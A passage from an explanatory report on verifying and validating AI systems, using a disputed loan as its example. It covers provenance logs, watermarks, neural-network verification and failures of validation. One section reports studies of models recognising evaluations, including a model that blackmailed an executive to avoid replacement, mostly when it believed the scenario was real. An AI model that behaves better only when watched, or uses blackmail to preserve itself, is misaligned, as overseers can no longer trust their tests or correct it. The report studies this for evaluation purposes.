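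These tests need no cooperation from the provider, so they are useful to journalists and consumer groups. They are weak evidence about the loan because they measure a service's general behaviour at the time of the test, and the version that priced the loan may be gone by the time of the dispute. Song adds that nobody can detect substitution from the text alone if the provider does it rarely. A provider that recognises test requests could also send only those to the advertised model.

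Tests without a shared seed can be easy to fool. One simple test measures the average probability that a trusted copy of the model assigns to the service's tokens. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of a compressed model until this average matched the original's, and detection fell almost to chance, though Token-DiFR still worked. For open models, the tester can avoid the problem by sending requests at temperature zero and replaying them on a trusted copy.

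### A worked protocol: experiment non-repudiation

Another option is to record the run as it happens. Keita and Homan, whose definition of agent non-repudiation appeared earlier, designed their tool K-Veritas mainly for what they call experiment non-repudiation. Its purpose is to tie a reported result to a particular run, so that the researcher can't later alter or deny what the computation produced. A lender could use it when it tells a regulator that its pricing model predicted defaults with 94 per cent accuracy:

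1. The lender's engineer starts the test through K-Veritas, which runs alongside it as an observer.
2. The observer saves what the program prints, hashes the code before and after, and measures processor, memory and GPU use every second.
3. At the end, it combines all this into a record *R* and sends only Hash(*R*) to an independent signing service.
4. The service returns a signature on the hash.
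5. The regulator recomputes the hash from the record and runs the signature check.

The engineer must not hold the signing key, because she could then change 91 per cent to 94 and sign the result again, as a lender that signs its own log could. Sending the service only the hash keeps the test data private, but it also prevents the service from judging whether the record is plausible.

Keita and Homan state the protection as a bound on forgery. If *R* is the record that the observer made and *R*\* is one that a cheat presents, then

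Pr[the check accepts *R*\* and *R*\* ≠ *R*] ≤ *ε*(sig) + *ε*(hash).

Here *ε*(sig) is the chance of forging a signature and *ε*(hash) is the chance of finding two records with the same hash. Both are practically zero. But the bound assumes that the observer made an accurate record, and the observer runs on the engineer's computer. If she could imitate the observer, she might get the service to sign the hash of an invented record.

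Someone who controls the operating system or the hardware can defeat the software by feeding the observer false measurements. Keita and Homan acknowledge other attacks too. Anyone who steals the service's key can sign anything. An engineer can also write a program that keeps the GPU busy and then prints a number she chose. The hardware measurements make this harder but not impossible, since the fake has to look like real work.

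The service can expose some selective reporting. It registers every run made under the observer, including failed ones, so a regulator can see that the lender kept one run out of 20. If the lender made the other 19 runs on another computer without the observer, the regulator can't see them.

The public records vary in strength. One covers a training run of almost two and a half hours and contains 7,200 hardware measurements. Another covers a 1.8-second evaluation and contains only eight, too few, according to its report, to judge whether they fit a real computation. A single loan decision would probably resemble the short run. Its record could still tie "6.9 per cent" to a hash of the code and the model file, but it would be weaker evidence that the calculation took place.

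### C2PA manifests and watermarks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed record, called a manifest, to a file such as an image or video. The manifest can name the tool that made the file and list later edits. It also includes a hash of the content to expose unrecorded changes.

A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content. For text, a common design uses a secret key to divide the possible words at each step into two halves, and makes the model slightly favour one half. In 200 words without a watermark, about 100 should come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 7. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations higher, and would occur by chance in about one in 90,000 such texts. An offer that consists mainly of an amount, a rate and a term gives the model almost no choice of words, so it can hardly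 hold a watermark.

Both kinds of mark can disappear. A screenshot doesn't carry over the manifest, and some websites strip manifests from uploaded files. Rewriting or translating a text weakens its watermark, and cropping or compressing an image can damage its watermark. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person made the content.

Marks can also lead to false attribution. A manifest's signature shows who made its claims, but the claims may be false. If someone uses a signing camera to photograph a fake image on a screen, the photo gets a genuine manifest. An attacker who learns a watermark's pattern may be able to add it to text that the model never wrote. Watermarks also usually survive small edits. If the lender's model wrote a long watermarked letter offering 6.9 per cent and somebody changed the rate to 8.9, a detector would still attribute the letter to the model. A signature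 on the whole letter would expose the change.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. There are exceptions, such as for tools that only help with standard editing. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus gives providers of systems already on the market by then until 2 December 2026 to comply.

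The duty is meant to help people recognise artificial content. A mark can satisfy it without naming the model, the lender or the customer. If the lender's system writes offer letters, the mark could show an applicant that software wrote hers, but she would still need the lender's signature to prove what the lender offered.

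## What does verifying an AI system establish?

Even if a lender can prove that model 4.2 produced the rate of 6.9 per cent, it still has to verify the system to show that the lender's own pricing rules called for that rate. How much verification establishes depends on what people have specified, and they may have specified very little for a system that learns from data.

### Two definitions

The software engineer Barry Boehm summed up verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025), which covers AI testing, defines verification as confirmation, through objective evidence, that a system has met "specified requirements", and validation as the same kind of confirmation for the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary for AI, uses the same wording for both terms, and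 NIST's AI Risk Management Framework uses the same definition of validation. Under IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verification and validation, engineers verify the product of each development stage against the conditions set at the start of that stage. Validation includes asking whether the system solves the right problem.

A lender might require every interest rate to fall between 5 and 12 per cent, and the rate in its accounts to match the rate in the offer. It can verify that its system meets both requirements without knowing whether a loan at 12 per cent suits anyone who wants a new roof, which is a question for validation.

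The machine learning term "validation data" is confusing. ISO/IEC defines it as data that developers use to compare candidate models, so a developer who reports 94 per cent accuracy on it may have picked the best of five models without validating any of them.

### When the specification is a set of examples

For conventional software, someone writes a rule, such as "refuse the loan if debts exceed income", and a tester checks the program against it. Developers train a learned model on thousands of past loans, adjusting its weights until its answers roughly fit the recorded outcomes. Nobody has specified the right answer for an applicant unlike any past borrower.

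In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, Pullum says the definitions of verification and validation stay the same for AI, but the work becomes harder. She cites a 2019 survey in which engineers complained that they lacked an oracle, meaning a way to tell which output is right for each input. They also said that a learned system can't be 100 per cent accurate, that its behaviour depends heavily on its training data, and that nobody knows how it will respond to untested inputs. Pullum adds that there is no strong guarantee of when a dataset is large enough, and no settled measure of how much of a model's behaviour a set of tests covers.

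The examples can also be wrong. ISO/IEC notes that "ground truth", the usual name for the answer attached to an example, need not match the real world. If loan officers recorded some reliable borrowers as bad risks, a model that reproduced their records perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes.

Developers can still specify some requirements, such as limits on the rate or a rule that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. *Metamorphic testing*, which Pullum lists as an answer to the missing oracle, compares a model's outputs on related inputs. A tester could add 1,000 euros to an applicant's income and check whether her rate rises, without knowing what her rate should be.

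### A small proof

Consider a model with two inputs, an applicant's income *x*₁ and her debts *x*₂, both in units of the average borrower's yearly income. It computes

*y* = 2·ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₂ − 0.5) − 0.2

and approves the loan if *y* is above 0. ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise, and many neural networks use large numbers of such functions. The lender wants to prove that the model approves everyone with an income from 0.9 to 1.1 and debts from 0.4 to 0.6.

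Testing each possible applicant would take far too long. *Interval bounds* cover them all at once by carrying the lowest and highest possible values through each step:

| Quantity | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| *x*₂ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | −0.1 to 1.1 |
| 2·ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0 to 2.2 |
| ReLU(*x*₂ − 0.5) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.3 |
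| *y* | 0.3 to 1.2 | −0.5 to 2.0 |

In the narrow range *y* is at least 0.3, so the model approves every such applicant. In the wide range the proof fails, because *y* might be as low as −0.5. An applicant with an income of 0.7 and debts of 0.8 gets that value, *y* = 0 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5, and the model refuses her. Anyone with the model can confirm this counterexample with a single run.

A failed proof doesn't always mean that a counterexample exists. For example, ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.1) − 0.05 is always 0.05 for *x* from 0.4 to 0.6, because *x* cancels out. But interval bounds treat the two ReLU terms as if they could vary separately, so they give a lower bound of 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.05 = −0.15, which fails to prove that the result is positive. *Branch and bound* splits the range into smaller parts and bounds each one. With eight equal parts, the lower bound rises to 0.025, which completes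 the proof. Another improvement, *linear bound propagation*, keeps the bounds as formulas in *x*, so *x* still cancels out.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of Part 3 of the same series, also describes a method that uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The solver looks for an applicant in the narrow range whom the model refuses:

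1. The first ReLU is always active in this range, because *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.3. The second may or may not be, so there are two cases.
2. If *x*₂ is at most 0.5, then *y* = 2(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − 0.2, which is at least 0.6.
3. If *x*₂ is above 0.5, then *y* = 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 0.3, which is at least 0.3.
4. Neither case allows *y* to be 0 or less. No such applicant exists, so the property holds.

Each ReLU that could be either active or inactive can double the number of cases, so 50 of them can produce more than a quadrillion. The general problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network. Verifiers therefore trade off soundness and completeness. A sound verifier never claims to have proved a false property, and a complete one proves every property that holds. In exact arithmetic, interval bounds are sound but incomplete, as the cancelling example showed.

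None of this shows that approval is the right decision. The proof would still be correct if borrowers in the narrow range often defaulted. The counterexample may not be a fault in the model either, because refusing someone whose debts exceed her income could be sensible. In that case, the lender should correct its requirement rather than the model.

This kind of proof covers a range of applicants, unlike a cryptographic proof of inference. A lender could have a valid cryptographic proof that model 4.2 produced 8.9 per cent for one applicant and know nothing about how the model treats anyone else.

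### What current verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers each year in the VNN-COMP competition. Each task consists of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit, and the tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It solved 3,164 tasks (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

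Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it gave no wrong answers in the main track. That track grew to 24 sets of tasks in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 for the previous year.

The 94 per cent doesn't mean that these tools can verify 94 per cent of the networks in use. Researchers, including some of the competing teams, proposed the tasks, and the competitors voted on which ones belonged in the main track. Results also varied a lot by type of network:

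| Task | Parameters in the largest network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classification with VGG16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic sign recognition | About 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Image classification with vision transformers | 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

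The vision transformers are the closest in design to language models, and they were hard to verify even though their designers deliberately kept them tiny, with only two or three layers. Verification only had to show that a model's label stays the same if each pixel's colour values change by at most 1/255 of their range. The models classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary images correctly.

Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 of these tasks. That may be a real advance, but the task designers had removed most tasks with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could also get a near-perfect score. ACT gave ten wrong answers in other parts of the main track.

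In the sentence task, the tools verify only a small classifier, not the separate language model that turns each sentence into the list of 30 numbers the classifier reads. For each sentence, the designers generated variations with the same meaning and drew the smallest box that contained the resulting numbers. A proof covers everything in the box, but another rewording could fall outside it. Even so, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, although the designers had trained the classifiers to resist such changes.

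The 32-billion-parameter model in Solberg's test of cryptographic proofs has about 420,000 times as many parameters as the largest of these vision transformers. Ladner and colleagues cite a September 2026 preprint on ZonoGPT, which is meant to verify large GPT models, but the competition included no such task. Faster tools would not solve the problem of specifying what to prove. A property such as "*y* is above 0" is easy to state as a formula, but nobody has a formula for "the assistant chose a suitable loan".

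Verification tools might be able to handle the lender's pricing model if it is a neural network with a few dozen inputs. One useful property to check is that lower debts never lead to a higher rate when everything else is unchanged. Stating this property requires comparing two runs of the model, which a new file format in the 2026 competition allows. A secondary track had 50 tasks of this kind on collision-avoidance networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Those networks do a different job, but the result suggests that a lender shouldn't assume its model has this property without checking.

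### Mistakes by the verifiers

The verifiers are software too, and some gave wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, largely because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples.

A false counterexample is easy to expose, because the organisers can run the network on the input. A false proof is much harder to detect if no other tool finds a counterexample. In the long term, the organisers aim to require a proof that another program can check. A lender that wanted to show its verification results to an outsider, such as an applicant, would need the same kind of proof. If the lender's software only reported "proved", the outsider would have to trust both the lender and the tool.

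Rounding can also undermine a proof, because many verifiers calculate with exact numbers while the network runs on rounded ones. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the requirement by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. In 2026, they let a counterexample overrule a proof only if it met the requirement with no tolerance when they ran it on a fixed software setup. The small loan model's margin of 0.3 is far larger than any likely rounding error, but a proof with a margin of 0.000001 might not hold on the lender's computers.

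### Testing as verification by sample

Developers of larger systems mostly have to rely on tests. If a system fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the failure rate after *n* tests without a failure:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
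|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A system that fails 1 per cent or more of the time has at most about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. A lender whose system passes all 300 could still be making up to ten wrong decisions a day if it decides 1,000 applications daily. Showing that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

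The bound holds only for inputs like those in the sample. If six of the 300 test applicants were self-employed, the bound for self-employed people is 39 per cent. The tests must also be independent. If the tester wrote 30 applications and reworded each of them ten times, the bound could be closer to 9.5 per cent, since a fault that depends on the applicant's finances would show up in all ten versions or in none. If the lender fixes each failure and repeats the same 300 tests until they all pass, the formula no longer applies, and the lender needs new tests.

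The missing oracle also weakens the bound. If testers notice only half of the failures, the bound rises from 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. This is a serious problem for an assistant that recommends loans, because a poor recommendation can look reasonable.

Attackers don't choose inputs at random either. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page is looking for the rare input that works, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 among ordinary pages is weak evidence of how often an attack will succeed. Failures can also be hard to find. One set of VNN-COMP tasks was designed to contain counterexamples that the usual search methods struggle to find. Out of 60 tasks, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 45, while a simple baseline tool found none.

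A proof and a sample can therefore complement each other. The proof covers every input in a range, but only for a property that somebody could write as a formula. With a sample, the lender can test any property a person can judge, but learns little about rare cases.

### What the ISO/IEC 42119 series asks for

Part 2 of the series, on testing, appeared in November 2025 as a technical specification, which is a step below a full international standard. Organisations that follow it must test AI systems using the processes in the software-testing standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 and document the tests as it prescribes. They must also decide how to deal with each risk that testing can address.

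The lender would list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how harmful each failure is, and choose its tests accordingly. If it thought the model might misprice loans to self-employed people, it could include far more than six of them in its tests. A lender that never thought of this risk could follow the whole process and still miss it.

ISO/IEC adds two levels of testing to the usual ones. *Data quality testing* examines the data behind the model, and *model testing* examines whether the model performs acceptably in its intended context. They typically come after tests of individual pieces of code and before integration testing, which checks whether the parts of a system communicate correctly. Integration testing may be the most useful level for the disputed loan, because sending a 6.9 per cent offer through to the accounts software could have exposed a fault that changed the rate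 to 8.9 per cent, regardless of how good the pricing model was.

Part 3 covers formal methods (such as the small proof), simulation and evaluation, which complement testing. It is not yet a published standard. A vote on the final draft closed in September 2025, and the draft went back to the committee the following month. The American standards body ANSI has since listed a second draft with the same scope, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

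In the 2025 draft, ISO/IEC acknowledges that only "some" AI systems can be verified against specifications, and leaves organisations to choose the methods that suit them. To use formal methods, an organisation states the properties it wants, builds a mathematical model of the system, runs a verification tool and then keeps monitoring the system in use. Simulation is mainly for machines such as self-driving cars, which can be dangerous to test on real roads. Evaluation includes measuring calibration. If the lender's model is well calibrated, about 10 per cent of the borrowers it rates as having a 10 per cent risk of default will default.

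If a solver can neither prove nor disprove a property, the ISO/IEC draft suggests tightening the conditions, such as those on the inputs. This is legitimate, but the resulting proof may cover fewer applicants. A lender that narrowed the input range should say so in its report.

The series also has parts on red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and on systems that generate text from prompts. Both parts would be more relevant to the applicant's assistant than to the pricing model.

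### Updates and drift

A proof applies to only one set of weights. If retraining changes the last number in the small loan model from 0.2 to 0.6, the lowest value of *y* in the narrow range falls from 0.3 to −0.1, and the model now refuses an applicant with an income of 0.9 and debts of 0.6. The old proof is still correct, but for a model the lender no longer uses. Storing the same weights less precisely also changes the function, though usually by less. The lender should therefore copy the hash of the weights and software from its log into each proof and test report, so that an outsider can check whether it covers the model used to price a given loan.

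In conventional software, engineers can often retest only the part they changed and whatever depends on it. This is riskier for learned models, because retraining to fix one kind of error can change the model's answer to any input. Pullum lists this problem as CACE, for "change anything, change everything". After retraining, the lender has to repeat its proofs and draw a new sample of tests, including for groups of applicants that the update wasn't meant to affect.

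Verification can also go out of date while the model stays the same. ISO/IEC uses "concept drift" for a change in the statistical properties of the input data that makes a model perform worse. If prices rise and people borrow more, a proof for a narrow range would still hold, but that range might include only 35 per cent of the lender's applicants, down from 60 per cent. The bound from 300 clean tests might no longer hold, because it depends on future applicants resembling those in the sample.

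Many machine-learning researchers would call this data drift, and reserve "concept drift" for a change in the right answers. After a rise in unemployment, for example, people with the same income and debts may default more often. The lender's proofs and its tests against old records could still succeed, because they would check the system against outdated requirements.

In Part 2, ISO/IEC calls it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically while a system is in use. A fixed timetable could leave a fault undiscovered for months, so the lender should also decide in advance which events require new tests. These could include any change to the hash of the weights or a marked rise in the share of applicants outside the tested range.

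## Why can a verified system still be unfit for use?

Suppose the lender has proved that its pricing model never gives an applicant a higher rate for having lower debts, and has found no failures in 3,000 test applications. The system could still be unfit for borrowers who need a new roof. Its requirements may specify the wrong goal, its applicants may differ from those in the tests, or the tests may not measure what the lender thinks they measure. Validation should catch these faults. The best-documented examples come from hospitals and software engineering.

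### A good prediction of the wrong thing

A 2019 study in *Science* by Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and Mullainathan examined a program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Health need is hard to measure, so the developer trained the program to predict each patient's medical costs instead. With records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one teaching hospital, the researchers could compare each patient's score with their later costs and illness.

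The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally ill White patients, partly because they had less access to care. The program treated this lower cost as lower need. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

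A tester who checked the program against its specification, which was to predict costs, would have passed it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* calls this fault label bias and recommends asking whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for what patients need. This question has to come before any accuracy test, because a more accurate cost predictor would have had the same problem. When Obermeyer's team changed the target to one that combined cost with health, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

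As *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, these results come from one algorithm at one medical centre, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. The same mechanism could easily occur in lending. If the lender's model predicts missed payments, a borrower who makes every payment by borrowing from her brother counts as a success. That may be good enough for the lender's accounts, but not for a system meant to offer people loans they can afford.

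### The same model at two lenders

A model can also have the right target and work well for only some of the organisations that buy it. Suppose the specification says that a model must flag 90 per cent of future defaulters and clear 95 per cent of everyone else. Two lenders use it on 10,000 applicants each, and it meets the specification exactly at both:

| | Lender A, where 10% default | Lender B, where 1% default |
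|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters | 1,000 | 100 |
| Defaulters flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Reliable borrowers | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 450 | 495 |
| Share of flagged applicants who would default | 67% | 15% |

In general, if *b* is the share of applicants who would default, *s* the share of defaulters the model flags and *c* the share of reliable borrowers it clears, the last row is

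*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)).

The specification fixes *s* and *c* but leaves out *b*, which depends on who applies. For lender B to match lender A's 67 per cent, the model would have to clear about 99.5 per cent of reliable borrowers.

Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on what the errors cost. Suppose a default costs each lender 4,000 euros and a good loan earns 1,000. If both refuse everyone the model flags, lender A avoids 3.6 million euros in losses and gives up 450,000 in profit, while lender B avoids 360,000 and gives up 495,000. Lender B would do better to approve everyone. If a default cost 10,000 euros, both lenders would gain by using the model, but lender B would still be refusing 495 reliable people to stop 90 defaults, and those people might reasonably object even if the lender was satisfied.

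### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the hospitalisations.

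"External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients" reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63 for a model whose developer, Epic, had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the alert threshold studied, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalisations.

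Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. The original model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by predicting sepsis that somebody had noticed.

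Later studies elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version, so Michigan's figure alone would have been a poor guide to the model's performance at another hospital.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, using the scores it produced in real time. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases:

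| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | False alarms among patients without sepsis | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 4% | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, where the old one's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also held up when the researchers counted only warnings that came before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But although MetroHealth had the best AUC and a third of Oregon's false alarm rate, a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis because sepsis was rarer there, which is the same problem the lenders had. The threshold doesn't transfer between sites either. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught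 fewer than 60 per cent of its cases.

The 60 per cent figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which removed 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases from the analysis. The model therefore gave a usable early warning for at most about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there (60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent).

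At all four sites, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The evidence for the second version is much better than for the first, but it doesn't establish that patients benefit, because the study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. By August 2025, 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still used the first.

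### Tests that reject correct answers

Hospitals could at least compare the scores with patients' records. If the test itself is faulty, the developer may learn very little from a good or bad result. For about 18 months, AI companies used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to show how well their models write software. Each problem comes from a real fault in an open-source project. The model receives the code and a description of the fault, and it passes if its fix satisfies a hidden set of automatic tests.

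Three engineers checked each of the 1,699 candidate problems for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them.

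In 35.5 per cent of the 138 problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention. One problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests also covered features that the description left out. A further 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that a strong model found hard. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark, so it does not show that most of the benchmark is broken. If no honest model could solve those 82 problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent.

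Some models also seem to have passed by recalling material from their training. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the problems. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions for some tasks, so they had probably seen them in training. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that the engineers considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter from the project's later release notes. The hidden tests required that parameter, although the description did not.

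Bad tests lower a capable model's score and memorised answers raise any model's, so nobody can correct the total without checking each problem. OpenAI has stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI had a stake in the result because its models compete on the benchmark, but it published examples that others can check, and its own model was among those it found had memorised answers.

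A lender could make both mistakes on a small scale. Its tests might reject a correct offer letter because it says "6.90%" instead of "6.9 per cent". If a supplier trained its model on the same public file of old loans that the lender uses for testing, the model may do well on that file and badly on next month's applicants.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pricing formula, a language model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, even if nobody intended it to. Volkswagen deliberately built this behavior into its diesel cars, with software that detected an emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes until the test was over.

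Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which was which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. This shows that models can often recognise a test when asked, but not that they change their behaviour because of it.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) offers some evidence that models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 learned that it was about to be replaced and had the means to blackmail the responsible executive. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that it was in a test. The scenario was contrived, and what a model writes about its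 own beliefs is weak evidence. Something else about the runs may also explain both the statement and the behaviour. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, intervened more directly and found that awareness of a test made models less likely to break rules covertly.

These models are more than a year old, and current ones may have quite different rates. But whatever the exact rates, even 3,000 clean tests are weak evidence of how the applicant's assistant will behave in use if it is more careful with obviously invented web pages than with real ones. Its operator would do better to test it on copies of real pages and real requests, and to keep checking a sample of what it does for customers.

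### What validation has to include

Validation starts with a written statement of the system's purpose, specific enough that a result could contradict it. "Price loans accurately" is too vague. "Set rates for home-improvement loans of 5,000 to 50,000 euros to salaried and self-employed applicants, so that borrowers can repay without hardship" is better because it specifies the people, the product and an outcome, though the lender would still need to define how it measures hardship.

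The test data then have to represent the people in that statement, which is harder for a lender than for a hospital. A hospital eventually finds out which patients had sepsis, whether or not the model flagged them, but a lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. If its records contain only approved borrowers, a model can perform very well on them and still be badly wrong about everyone else. One remedy is to approve a small random share of the applicants the lender would normally refuse. The lender loses some money to defaults, but this is probably the only direct way to find out whether such applicants would repay.

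If a loan officer makes the final decision, the lender needs to validate the officer and the model together. At lender B, 85 per cent of flagged applicants are reliable, so an officer who dismissed every flag without opening the file would be right about 85 per cent of them but would catch no defaulters. A more cautious officer might refuse everyone the model flagged, and the model's accuracy would be the same. A useful trial would compare officers who see the model's output with officers who don't, and count the defaults and the reliable applicants refused in each group.

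Monitoring after release can be slow or misleading. Defaults on a ten-year loan may take years to appear, so the lender has to watch for earlier signs, such as late payments or complaints that the rate in the account differs from the offer. The system can also alter the data that people use to judge it. Wong and colleagues warn in their 2026 study that an alert may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics. Their definition of sepsis includes both, so the orders may make the alert look correct. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small there.

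### A trial in breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden is a good example of validation in real use. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard arm, two radiologists read every scan. In the other, a program scored each scan for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read most scans, and two read those with the highest scores.

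Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. False alarms were about as common in both groups, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with AI support.

Some cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily an improvement. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and are often ones that the screening missed. In the results published in *The Lancet* in 2026, there were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI-supported arm and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the new method was not much worse, which is what the trial set out to test.

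The study compared two complete ways of working, including the radiologists, on the women who would be screened. It doesn't cover other countries, other programs or deaths from breast cancer. The Epic results suggest that a hospital with a different scanner or less experienced radiologists would still need some local evidence.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases its rules on intended use. Since February 2026, its quality rules for device makers have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires a manufacturer to validate that a product can meet the requirements of its specified application or intended use. In non-binding guiding principles from 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts also ask developers of machine-learning devices to test under clinically relevant conditions, look at how people and the model perform together,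 and monitor models after release.

Updates are a problem for this approach, because a retrained model is in effect a new product. The FDA lets a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will validate each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

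Most AI devices reach the US market because the manufacturer has shown that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, often without a trial like MASAI. Some software that supports a clinician's judgement doesn't count as a device, provided that, among other things, the clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. In those cases, the hospital may be the only organisation able to validate the software.

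### Models in banks

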